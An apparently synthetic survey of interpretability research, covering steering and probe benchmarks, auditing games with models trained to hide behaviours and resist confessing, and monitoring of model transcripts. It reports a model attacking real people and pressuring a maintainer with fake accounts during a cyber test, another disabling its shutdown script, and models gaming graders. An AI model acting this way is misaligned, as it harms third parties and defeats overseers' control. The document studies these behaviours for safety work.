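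Targeted repair means removing one fault without causing others. Model editing has a technical objective that nearly matches this use, just as counterfactuals have one that nearly matches recourse, so much of the testing can be automated. But the tests have to include more than the original question. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead, and a developer who checked only that the model had stopped giving the answer would count those repairs as successes.

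## Which methods for language models have been shown to help, and with what?

Since 2025, researchers have been testing interpretability methods for language models against simple alternatives such as prompting. In several of these tests, the simple alternative did better. Most of the models tested were small or a year or two old, so the results are only indirect evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

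### Changing what a model writes

Steering is meant to let people control a model's output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each layer they studied. For each concept, they had a language model write 72 texts that contained it and collected 72 ordinary responses that did not. Most methods used these examples to find a direction in the activations, but the sparse autoencoders were already trained and had a label for each direction.

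The researchers then gave the steered model ten everyday instructions per concept. They used five to choose the steering strength and five for the test. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

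A fluent response that mentions bridges throughout but ignores the question scores 0, because a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. If the response instead partly answers the question and gets a 1 for that, it scores 1.5.

The simple alternative was a prompt, written by a language model, that asked Gemma to include the concept in its answers. The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the example texts. In a separate test, they scored how well each method detected the concept in new texts. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

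| Method | Steering, 2 billion parameters | Steering, 9 billion parameters | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |

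Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. It was the only steering method that performed nearly as well as prompting, and it did so only on the smaller model.

Prompting's score rose by half from the smaller model to the larger one, while the steering methods' scores stayed level or fell. Two model sizes are too few for a confident forecast, but the results suggest that prompting's lead has probably grown in current models, which follow instructions far better than Gemma 2 does.

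The probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer, which shows why detection and control need separate tests. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (c + n, n), where c is the strength of the concept and n is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second number from the first gives c exactly, so the best detector has weights of 1 and −1. But the concept changes only the first number. Steering by adding (1, −1) also lowers the second, which may disrupt whatever else the model uses it for.

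A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, nearly as high as the best methods, so many of the concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary. A high score here is therefore weak evidence that a probe could detect something more abstract, such as deception.

### A partial defence of sparse autoencoders

Bad labels caused some of the autoencoders' poor results. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the example texts to pick the best direction for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, however, so the direction that best detected a concept was still not a good one for making the model produce it.

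In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) looked for better directions in the larger Gemma model. They ran it on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic, and matched autoencoder directions to the tags. They discarded directions that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. Steered with these directions, the model scored close to the LoRA fine-tuning in *AxBench*, but below prompting.

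This is good evidence that some autoencoder directions steer well. It is weaker evidence that a developer who starts with a particular concept to steer towards, as developers usually do, will find a direction for it, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose their concepts partly by which directions worked. Their procedure also requires labelled texts, which removes much of the appeal of a method meant to find concepts without labels.

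Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that comparing a method with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train models to follow instructions. Even if it is, users need that comparison, because someone who wants a poem about baseball can simply ask the model for one.

Steering makes more sense when prompting is unlikely to work. For example, some models can detect that they are being tested, and a prompt that says otherwise may not change this. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes Anthropic's work on this problem with a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering was more effective than complex interpretability methods. *AxBench* did not cover such cases. It also did not test whether steering is harder for users to override than a prompt, though Wu and colleagues give that possible advantage as one reason for wanting an alternative to prompting.

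### Locating mechanisms

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark for circuit discovery that compares ways of locating mechanisms in five models on four tasks. One part tests methods for finding which connections between components are most important for a task. The other tests methods for finding where a model stores an intermediate result in its activations.

For connections, the score is the area under a curve of a circuit's faithfulness at many sizes. A method whose circuit restores 80% of the performance with a tenth of the connections therefore scores higher than one that needs half of them. The methods that scored best were slope-based estimates of each connection's effect and mask optimisation, which trains a switch for every connection to learn which ones can stay off.

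An intermediate result might be whether to carry a one in an addition. Suppose a model is adding 12 and 13, and a researcher copies in the supposed "carry" value from a run on 17 and 15. If the method has correctly found where the model represents the carry, the answer should change from 25 to 35. The best method on this test was distributed alignment search, which learns from examples which directions to swap. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's own neurons, despite requiring extra training.

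According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants in a public competition on the same benchmark have since improved circuit discovery by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. They also did substantially better on intermediate results by using more flexible, non-linear transformations of the activations. This second gain is harder to interpret because a flexible transformation, like a complex probe, may be able to fit a pattern that the model itself doesn't use.

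Mueller and colleagues conclude that the field has made real progress, and their benchmark does show progress on measures of faithfulness. But nobody in the benchmark used a circuit to repair a model or predict a failure. Orgad and colleagues argue that a developer fixing a fault needs something more specific and legible than "layers 7 and 9 interact together". They also point out that much of this research studies how models predict a single next token, whereas people use them to write whole answers and carry out long tasks.

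The benchmark therefore helps researchers choose a method for locating mechanisms, but developers can't use it to judge whether locating them is worth the effort. Results for the strongest current models would mostly have to come from the companies that own them, because the methods need access to a model's weights and activations.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task on which they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage. The task was to detect harmful user requests, including those disguised to get past the model's safeguards.

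An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental quirks of its training examples. If an autoencoder's directions match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from only a few of them should ignore those quirks and work better on new kinds of request. The researchers trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested them on 3,850 more from different sources, with disguises that had not appeared in training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

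| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | Nearly perfect, including on the new kinds of prompt |
| One autoencoder direction | Could not even fit the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder directions | Worked on familiar kinds of prompt, but clearly worse on new ones |
| Ordinary probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations | Also significantly worse on new ones |

The last row helps explain the others. The probe was just as flexible as before, but it received only the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, so some of the information about harmful intent must have been lost in the reconstruction. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

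The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. From the directions that the sparse detectors relied on, Smith and colleagues learned that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. They removed these differences before the comparison, which put the autoencoders at a slight disadvantage, because an ordinary probe trained on the uncorrected data might have learned to look for brackets. They think they could plausibly have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time.

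*Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a similar experience in a separate project, where promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

Smith and colleagues reduced their work on autoencoders, citing other negative findings as well as their own. They still expected the method to help with exploring mysterious failures, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. All the tests so far had involved a concept that someone could name. If you can name a concept and collect examples of it, a method that learns from those examples has an obvious advantage over one trained without them.

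Plain probes have had more practical effect. By October 2026, OpenAI's internal monitoring included activation probes alongside reviews by language models and people, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). This shows that a leading developer finds probes practical on current models, but not how much they add. The natural alternative, having a language model read the conversation, scored almost as well in the *AxBench* detection test (0.929, compared with 0.940 for the probe). A probe's main advantage may be that it needs almost no extra computation, because it uses activations the model has already computed. To measure how much a probe adds, a developer would have to count the incidents that the other layers miss without it.

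### The auditing game

Audits for hidden aims are a fairer test of exploratory methods. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. This is evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind of access helped the other teams succeed. A team that can search the training data may find documents about the hidden aim without interpreting any activations. Four teams and one model are also too few to say much about any particular method.

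Other researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of access by replacing the human teams with a language model agent, which can repeat the same investigation many times with different tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this kind of test on their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Agents with these descriptions did better than agents with the comparison tools, and could succeed even without the training data. So information from inside the model can be enough to find a hidden aim, at least in a model built to have one.

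### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions always flattered the user, for example, while others subtly favoured Russia's interests or criticised proposals to regulate AI. The researchers trained each behaviour into one set of models using conversations that demonstrated it, and into another set using invented documents that described it.

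They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method gave a model examples of evasive answers to copy, and the tougher one also penalised confessions. They combined each planting method with each concealment method for all 14 behaviours, which gave 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It finished by submitting ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. Ten guesses make success easier, since a list of common faults might well include flattery, for example, but the agent had ten guesses whichever tool it used.

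| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has it write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
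| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering is the only tool in the table that uses the model's internals. The helper is a second language model that writes a varied set of inputs and collects the results. The large gap between the rates with and without the helper means that the agent's problem was how it used the techniques. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had no helper and could ask for a text continuation, it never did.

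Five of the tools read or changed activations: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same concealment training but had learned from demonstrations. On models with the tougher concealment training, the agent did nearly 4 points worse with the tools than without them.

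Averaged over all 56 models, these changes cancel out almost exactly. Honesty steering caused much of the decline. The other four tools average between 38% and 39%, about 3 points better than ordinary chat. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of model.

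This result is disappointing for sparse autoencoders, which had still seemed suited to finding the unexpected. Their one clear success was with a model that opposed AI regulation, one of the easiest models. The agent identified this opposition in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 when it could see autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of governments. But activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and two of the helpers raised it to 15.

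Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the activation tools helped find it. When the model had to write the user's side of conversations, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

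Several tools produced good clues that didn't lead to the right answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Something similar happened with the hidden hospital tags, where a classifier could find traces of the fault in explanations but people couldn't.

In one case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input format of programming competitions, a strong hint. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried a problem that would have exposed the cheating. Checking a hypothesis is fairly easy, but the agent first has to think of the right one.

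A tool can also distract the agent from more productive work. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent spent its time investigating. Agents that read the Petri summaries tested the model for themselves about a third as often as agents without them. Half of them used these tests to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries hardly ever raised. They found some behaviours this way but missed others that an agent with ordinary chat would normally find.

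The activation tools' raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers filtered it, and a different filter might change the ranking. They developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder concealment training, which may be one reason the tools did worse on models with the tougher training.

### How far the audit results carry over

The ranking of the tools also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Having a model continue raw text works well on models that learned from documents, because they may reproduce something like those documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 82.6% of runs on those with the tougher kind. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded only about 31% of the time on models that learned from demonstrations.

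The hardest group of models had learned from demonstrations and had the tougher training. On these models, 9 of 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four groups is most like a model that acquires a bad aim by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think even the hard models may be too easy, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave traces that are simple to find.

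In other ways the benchmark may understate what the tools can do in late 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may close some of the gap between finding a clue and using it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' better results also came from a newer kind of tool. The results of both studies favour methods that turn activations into sentences over methods that list features, perhaps because a language model can use a sentence more easily.

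Based on the results so far, an auditor should start with methods that need only prompts, using a helper to vary the prompts. Descriptions of activations are worth adding when these methods find nothing or when the model seems to be concealing something. The auditor then has to confirm any lead by testing the model's behaviour, as the successful agents did.

### Explaining a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project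 and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but no harm resulted.

The institute and Anthropic each investigated why the model had done this, and published their findings on the same day in October. In the institute's behavioural study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the model in simulated copies of the original test, read its reasoning and asked it questions. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

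In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it thought nobody was real. Telling the model in the prompt that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This counts against the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether the model accepted the statement and attacked anyway or treated the statement as part of the simulation.

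A model that attacks people it believes are real needs training to respect limits, while one that dismisses good evidence that they are real needs training to weigh that evidence properly. The model's written reasoning can't show which problem it has, because the justifications there were already unreliable. Its activations might, if they showed whether the model represented the target as real when it attacked. An investigator would then have to change that representation and see whether the attack stopped, because a representation can be present without affecting the decision.

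Lindsey argues for using interpretability in such investigations because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decision. Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into these investigations, and Lindsey cites the assessment of the AISI incident as an example.

It is hard to measure how much interpretability adds to the investigation of the AISI incident, because the investigators have no known answer to check their findings against. Researchers running an auditing game have one because they planted it. The case of Claude Opus 4.6 answering in Russian is stronger evidence for interpretability, because descriptions of the model's activations led investigators to faulty training data that people could inspect. Investigators of the AISI incident have no comparable way to confirm a reading of the model's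 activations unless it leads to a prediction they can test, such as that a particular change to the prompt or the training would prevent the attacks.

### Causes outside the model

Some of what investigators need to know about an incident isn't in the model's activations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In all four, the test instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the connection. Interpretability might help explain why Claude carried on, but it could not have revealed the faulty connection.

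Anthropic also found these incidents without interpretability. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. When bad behaviour leaves evidence in the text, a simple search followed by a model's review can cover hundreds of millions of transcripts.

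This approach depends on the text being informative. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, because a reviewer may accept a harmless reason given for an action. A model that writes down less of its reasoning would give reviewers even less information.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Concerns like these prompted the change of direction that Lindsey announced in December 2026. For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues to do some basic research,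 such as studying how training shapes what a model does in new situations.

Google DeepMind's team, which had already changed course, and Anthropic's team had both invested heavily in the more ambitious programme, so their decisions are some evidence about it. But those decisions are judgements about where the next gains are likely to come from, and a complete account of a model's mechanisms may still be possible.

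According to Lindsey, that complete account has been hard to achieve, but turning activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools that do this. This is consistent with the audit results, where such tools were among the more helpful ways of looking inside a model. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

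## Does the field need one shared taxonomy?

The field has good reason to keep a shared record of which methods have worked for which uses, but less reason to agree on a single taxonomy. The teams that audited and benchmarked language models each chose their own tasks, tools and terms, so their results are hard to combine. Chen and colleagues proposed their taxonomy partly to solve this problem. Other researchers have organised the field differently, and some doubt that anyone should start from a list of interpretability methods.

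### What a shared record would add

Suppose a hospital suspects that its X-ray model relies on a label printed by the scanner. Adebayo and colleagues have tested several methods on a similar fault, reliance on a hospital tag, so a shared record would give the hospital a starting point. Chen and colleagues ask researchers who establish a diagnostic to write down how they expect people to read it. The hospital could then check whether its staff read it that way.

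A shared record would also make claims comparable. In the SimEvals studies, people with SHAP scores did fairly well at spotting the missing-value bug but badly at judging the effect of raising a feature's value. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude either that SHAP helps people understand models or that it doesn't, depending on the test. If the record listed each result under the task it came from, the results would no longer seem to conflict.

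Finally, a shared taxonomy would make gaps easier to see. Eight technical objectives and five broad uses make 40 possible links, and each broad use contains many target use cases. Someone deciding what to study next could look for important uses with few or no tests.

### Links tested since 2021

Some of the people who proposed the taxonomy soon began testing links between methods and uses, in the SimEvals studies and in tests of saliency maps on simple drawings. The best-supported links in the field are now between sample importance and finding wrong labels, and between counterfactuals and the first step of recourse, which is finding a change that would make the model's output favorable.

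Researchers have also refuted or weakened several links between methods and uses, such as using saliency maps to find spurious signals that nobody suspected. The record should include these results too, because they can keep other teams from repeating a failure.

However, the results are scattered, and researchers still divide the field in different ways, such as by the source of a bug or the stage of a language model's workflow. Anyone comparing results across these schemes has to translate between them.

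### Looking up a method

Several earlier schemes also aim to help people choose an explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents a small decision tree based on the type of explanation a person wants. The tree accompanies a free IBM software toolkit with eight methods. The user decides whether one fixed explanation is enough, whether it should describe the data or the model, and whether it should cover one prediction or all of them. A few more choices lead to a method in the toolkit, or to a question mark if the toolkit has none that fits.

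Arya and colleagues use the tree to choose methods for three people at a bank. A loan officer who wants to check an approval gets a method that finds similar applicants. A refused applicant gets one that identifies which facts were enough for the refusal and which absent facts would have changed the decision. An executive who wants an overview gets a simpler model that stands in for the bank's.

The tree is too coarse to help someone choose between SHAP and a counterfactual for the refused applicant. Arya and colleagues put SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals at the end of the same branch, because all three explain one prediction in terms of its features. With the loan formula used earlier, the applicant would learn from SHAP that debt added 3 points, and from a counterfactual that paying off $2,900 would get them approved.

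*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) separates these cases by the user's question. It lists nine kinds of question and matches them to methods. "Why was I refused?" leads to feature attribution, among other methods, and "What would get me approved?" leads to counterfactuals. Someone who asks "What if my debt were higher?" needs a method that shows how the prediction changes with debt.

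The 2021 taxonomy has no separate technical objective for one of their questions. An approved applicant may want to know how much can change before the bank would refuse. An applicant with $20,000 of debt and $10,000 of savings scores 5 on the loan formula and can take on about $7,000 more debt before the score falls below 4.5.

The list also includes questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance, which a company can often answer without an interpretability method. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a model may benefit most from knowing its error rate on similar patients.

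Liao, Gruen and Miller based the matches on published research and had four more experts review them. The matches therefore show which questions a method should be able to answer, not how often people get the right answer from it. Liao, Gruen and Miller also used their list of questions in interviews with 20 designers at IBM, then added questions that came up. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues developed the approach into a design procedure and demonstrated it on a model that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

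### Looking up what an explanation must achieve

Other schemes specify requirements instead of methods. *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) proposes three requirements. Descriptive accuracy is how well an explanation captures what the model has learned, which is close to faithfulness. Relevancy means the explanation gives a particular audience insight into their problem, which is close to usefulness. Predictive accuracy is how well the model itself fits the data.

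The 2021 taxonomy has no equivalent of the last requirement, which matters greatly for scientific discovery. If a model predicts badly, a faithful explanation of it describes its mistakes. A developer may want that, but a biologist could mistake the explanation for a fact about cells. Murdoch and colleagues also warn against interpreting any part of a model that changes under small, reasonable changes to the data. Their scheme can help a scientist choose between a readable model, which suits fairly simple relationships, and a complex model analyzed after training. It doesn't show which analysis has worked for similar problems.

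Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, focus on the people who receive explanations. They object to labels such as "expert" and "end user", since a doctor and a patient may both be end users but need very different explanations. They distinguish formal knowledge from practical skill with tools and from personal experience. A person can have each kind of knowledge about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. They describe people's needs separately, as long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks.

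A record of test results should state what the participants already knew. The people who judged dog-breed classifiers, for instance, could often rely on their knowledge of dogs instead of the saliency maps.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, start from the situations in which people want explanations, such as debugging or making a decision. They asked specialists and online workers which qualities matter most in each situation, including faithfulness, brevity, stability, novelty and agreement with what the user already knows. Some of these qualities conflict. For instance, the grandmasters studying AlphaZero needed novelty, so an explanation that only confirmed what they already knew would not have taught them anything.

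For people deciding whether to rely on a model, Liao, Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring whether an explanation conveys the model's uncertainty. They point out that the common test, in which people predict the model's output, doesn't measure this. Someone could predict every output, including the mistaken ones, without knowing which to doubt.

But their surveys measure what people think they need, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted a model's outputs better with the explanations they rated higher. Researchers can use the survey answers to help decide what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

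| Scheme | Starting point | What a user can look up |
|---|---|---|
| Arya and colleagues | The type of explanation wanted | A method in the toolkit, or a gap in it |
| Liao, Gruen and Miller | The user's question | Methods meant to answer it |
| Murdoch and colleagues | A problem, its data and an audience | Whether to use a readable model or a later analysis |
| Suresh and colleagues | The person receiving the explanation | What they know and which tasks they need to do |
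| Liao, Zhang and colleagues | The situation of use | Which qualities people consider most important |
| Chen and colleagues | A target use case or a technical objective | Methods with evidence behind them, once researchers have supplied it |

The field can use these schemes together. Researchers could label a test result with the user's question, the participants' knowledge and the technical objective, and people could search by any of them. But the first five schemes would still need the evidence that Chen and colleagues ask for, because none of them records how well a method worked.

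### Judging research by the actions it makes possible

In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues argued that the field has enough methods but lacks criteria for success. They proposed judging research by whether it is actionable. They called an insight about a model actionable if it guides a decision that people would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability research.

Orgad and colleagues grade research on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe an action, and validation is how much evidence they give that it helps. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is low on both. A detailed but untested proposal for training a model more efficiently is high on concreteness and low on validation. They rate the chess study highly on both, although it had no control group, so the cause of a benefit can be uncertain even when a study is rated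 highly.

They also list who might act on a finding and what each audience needs:

| Audience | Possible action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Choose training data, or strengthen or remove a behaviour | Analysis of individual examples and ways to change behaviour |
| Engineers deploying a model | Fix failures in a particular product | Explanations of the model's errors |
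| Specialists such as doctors | Check the model's reasoning and improve how they work | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Accept or override an answer | A plain-language reason and controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules or require transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

Their checklist asks researchers to:

- define a specific problem that the research should eventually help solve
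- identify who will use the findings
- propose concrete actions
- carry out the actions, where possible, and show their effects
- test on large models and realistic data
- measure success by whether a method beats prompting or fine-tuning, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives its audience explanations they can use.

As evidence of the problem, Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This is a poor estimate for the whole field. It could be too low, because the workshop's theme probably attracted researchers who were already trying to be practical, or too high, because one critical reviewer was enough to count a paper. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, who found that most citations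 of interpretability papers don't credit them with changing how people train, design or evaluate models.

Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives. A researcher can publish a new method without showing an application, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. The same incentives would slow work on a shared taxonomy, because researchers would have to test existing methods repeatedly to fill it in, which is useful to everyone but earns little credit.

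The audience table lists only the kind of output each group needs, so it doesn't replace the taxonomy. An engineer learns from it that they need explanations of errors, but not whether attribution or activation patching is more likely to provide them. The checklist is a good guide to producing results worth recording.

The two proposals differ over what counts as success. Suppose the tennis-racket team correctly finds that its detector relies on people, but nobody acts on the finding. Chen and colleagues would count a method that reliably gives this insight as a working diagnostic. Orgad and colleagues see practical value in the finding only if it guides a decision, such as repairing the detector or delaying its release. Their standard is closer to what users want, but a sound method can fail it because a company ignored the result. A shared record could list separately how accurate the insight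 was and what effect acting on it had.

### Starting from the goal

*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) challenges the idea that opaque models are a problem in themselves. People who ask for interpretability often want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Krishnan argues that treating interpretability as the problem leads people to overlook other solutions. For example, a regulator who suspects a bank of discrimination could compare refusal rates for applicants who differ in race but have similar finances, without explaining any single decision.

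Krishnan also argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, says one source of confusion is treating an account of how a neural network produced an answer as a reason to accept it. Such an account does not justify the answer, just as a description of someone's firing neurons would not justify their opinion.

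Chen and colleagues largely accept these points. They cite Krishnan in arguing that interpretability is only one possible set of tools, and they tell teams to try simpler diagnostics first. Yet the upper half of their taxonomy lists only interpretability methods. The regulator would find feature attribution there but no comparison of refusal rates. This conflict is easy to fix by adding simple alternatives to the record and reporting their results beside the rest.

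Sometimes the explanation is the goal. Under the EU's AI Act, some people will have a right to an explanation of a decision, whatever they plan to do with the explanation. Pedeferri agrees that the concepts need clearer definitions but defends explainability partly because people have a right to understand how algorithms assess them. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

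Google DeepMind's interpretability team also starts from the goal and tries the simplest methods first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an investigation that shows how much these methods can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut the model down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

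The team read Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They ended their investigation without examining any activations.

A taxonomy would have added little to this investigation, because the team could test its idea by editing a prompt. Trials take much more time and money when they involve radiologists reading scans or loan applicants who may take a year to reapply. A record of earlier results is most useful in those cases, because users can't try every method.

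The team's experience also supports linking methods to uses. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and now thinks it would have progressed faster by testing them on tasks instead of measuring how well they reconstructed activations, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for any particular purpose. The team later concluded that autoencoders are better suited to exploration than to studying a known concept, and a shared record could include that finding.

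### Research without a use in view

At a workshop in December 2025, David Bau responded to the pragmatic programme with a story about glass, which he recounts in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). Around 1600, Venetian glassmakers were making lenses for spectacles, which were obviously useful. In 1609, Galileo used the local glass to build an improved telescope, which the Venetian Senate valued for spotting distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter.

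Orgad and colleagues read Bau as arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful. Bau goes further and says that AI gives people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart, and that they should use it to study what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical value. Bau does not reject practical research, but thinks the most important kind expands human understanding, as the chess study does.

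The Galileo story offers only limited support for undirected research, because Galileo had a question to answer, even though he had no practical use in mind. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text.

Another example, from AI, is the discovery of induction heads, attention components that continue repeated patterns. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits this discovery with leading to better designs for another type of language model. Such examples show that exploration can produce useful results, but not how often it does, because people seldom list the explorations that didn't.

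Others defend the goal of complete understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what the model is doing. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if researchers must always beat simple alternatives on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it improves understanding.

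Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers in the field should follow their curiosity, though team members disagree about how many. The team thinks too many already do so because they enjoy it. It recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that can test the insight. It also describes a longer project, in which researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, without a clear goal, and found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They asked only afterwards whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to manipulate.

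People can consult a taxonomy when they need a method without hindering this kind of exploration, but the taxonomy becomes an obstacle if reviewers or funders require new methods to fit it. A strict rule that new methods must fit one of the 2021 clusters would have excluded probes, circuits and the vectors from the chess study. Chen and colleagues called their taxonomy incomplete and proposed no such rule, but reviewers or funders could come to use any popular list that way.

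### When results don't transfer

A record of past results is useful only if those results hold in settings nobody has tested, and often they don't. LIME seemed to help students predict a model's outputs on income data but hardly helped on film reviews. In the audits, how well raw-text continuation worked depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

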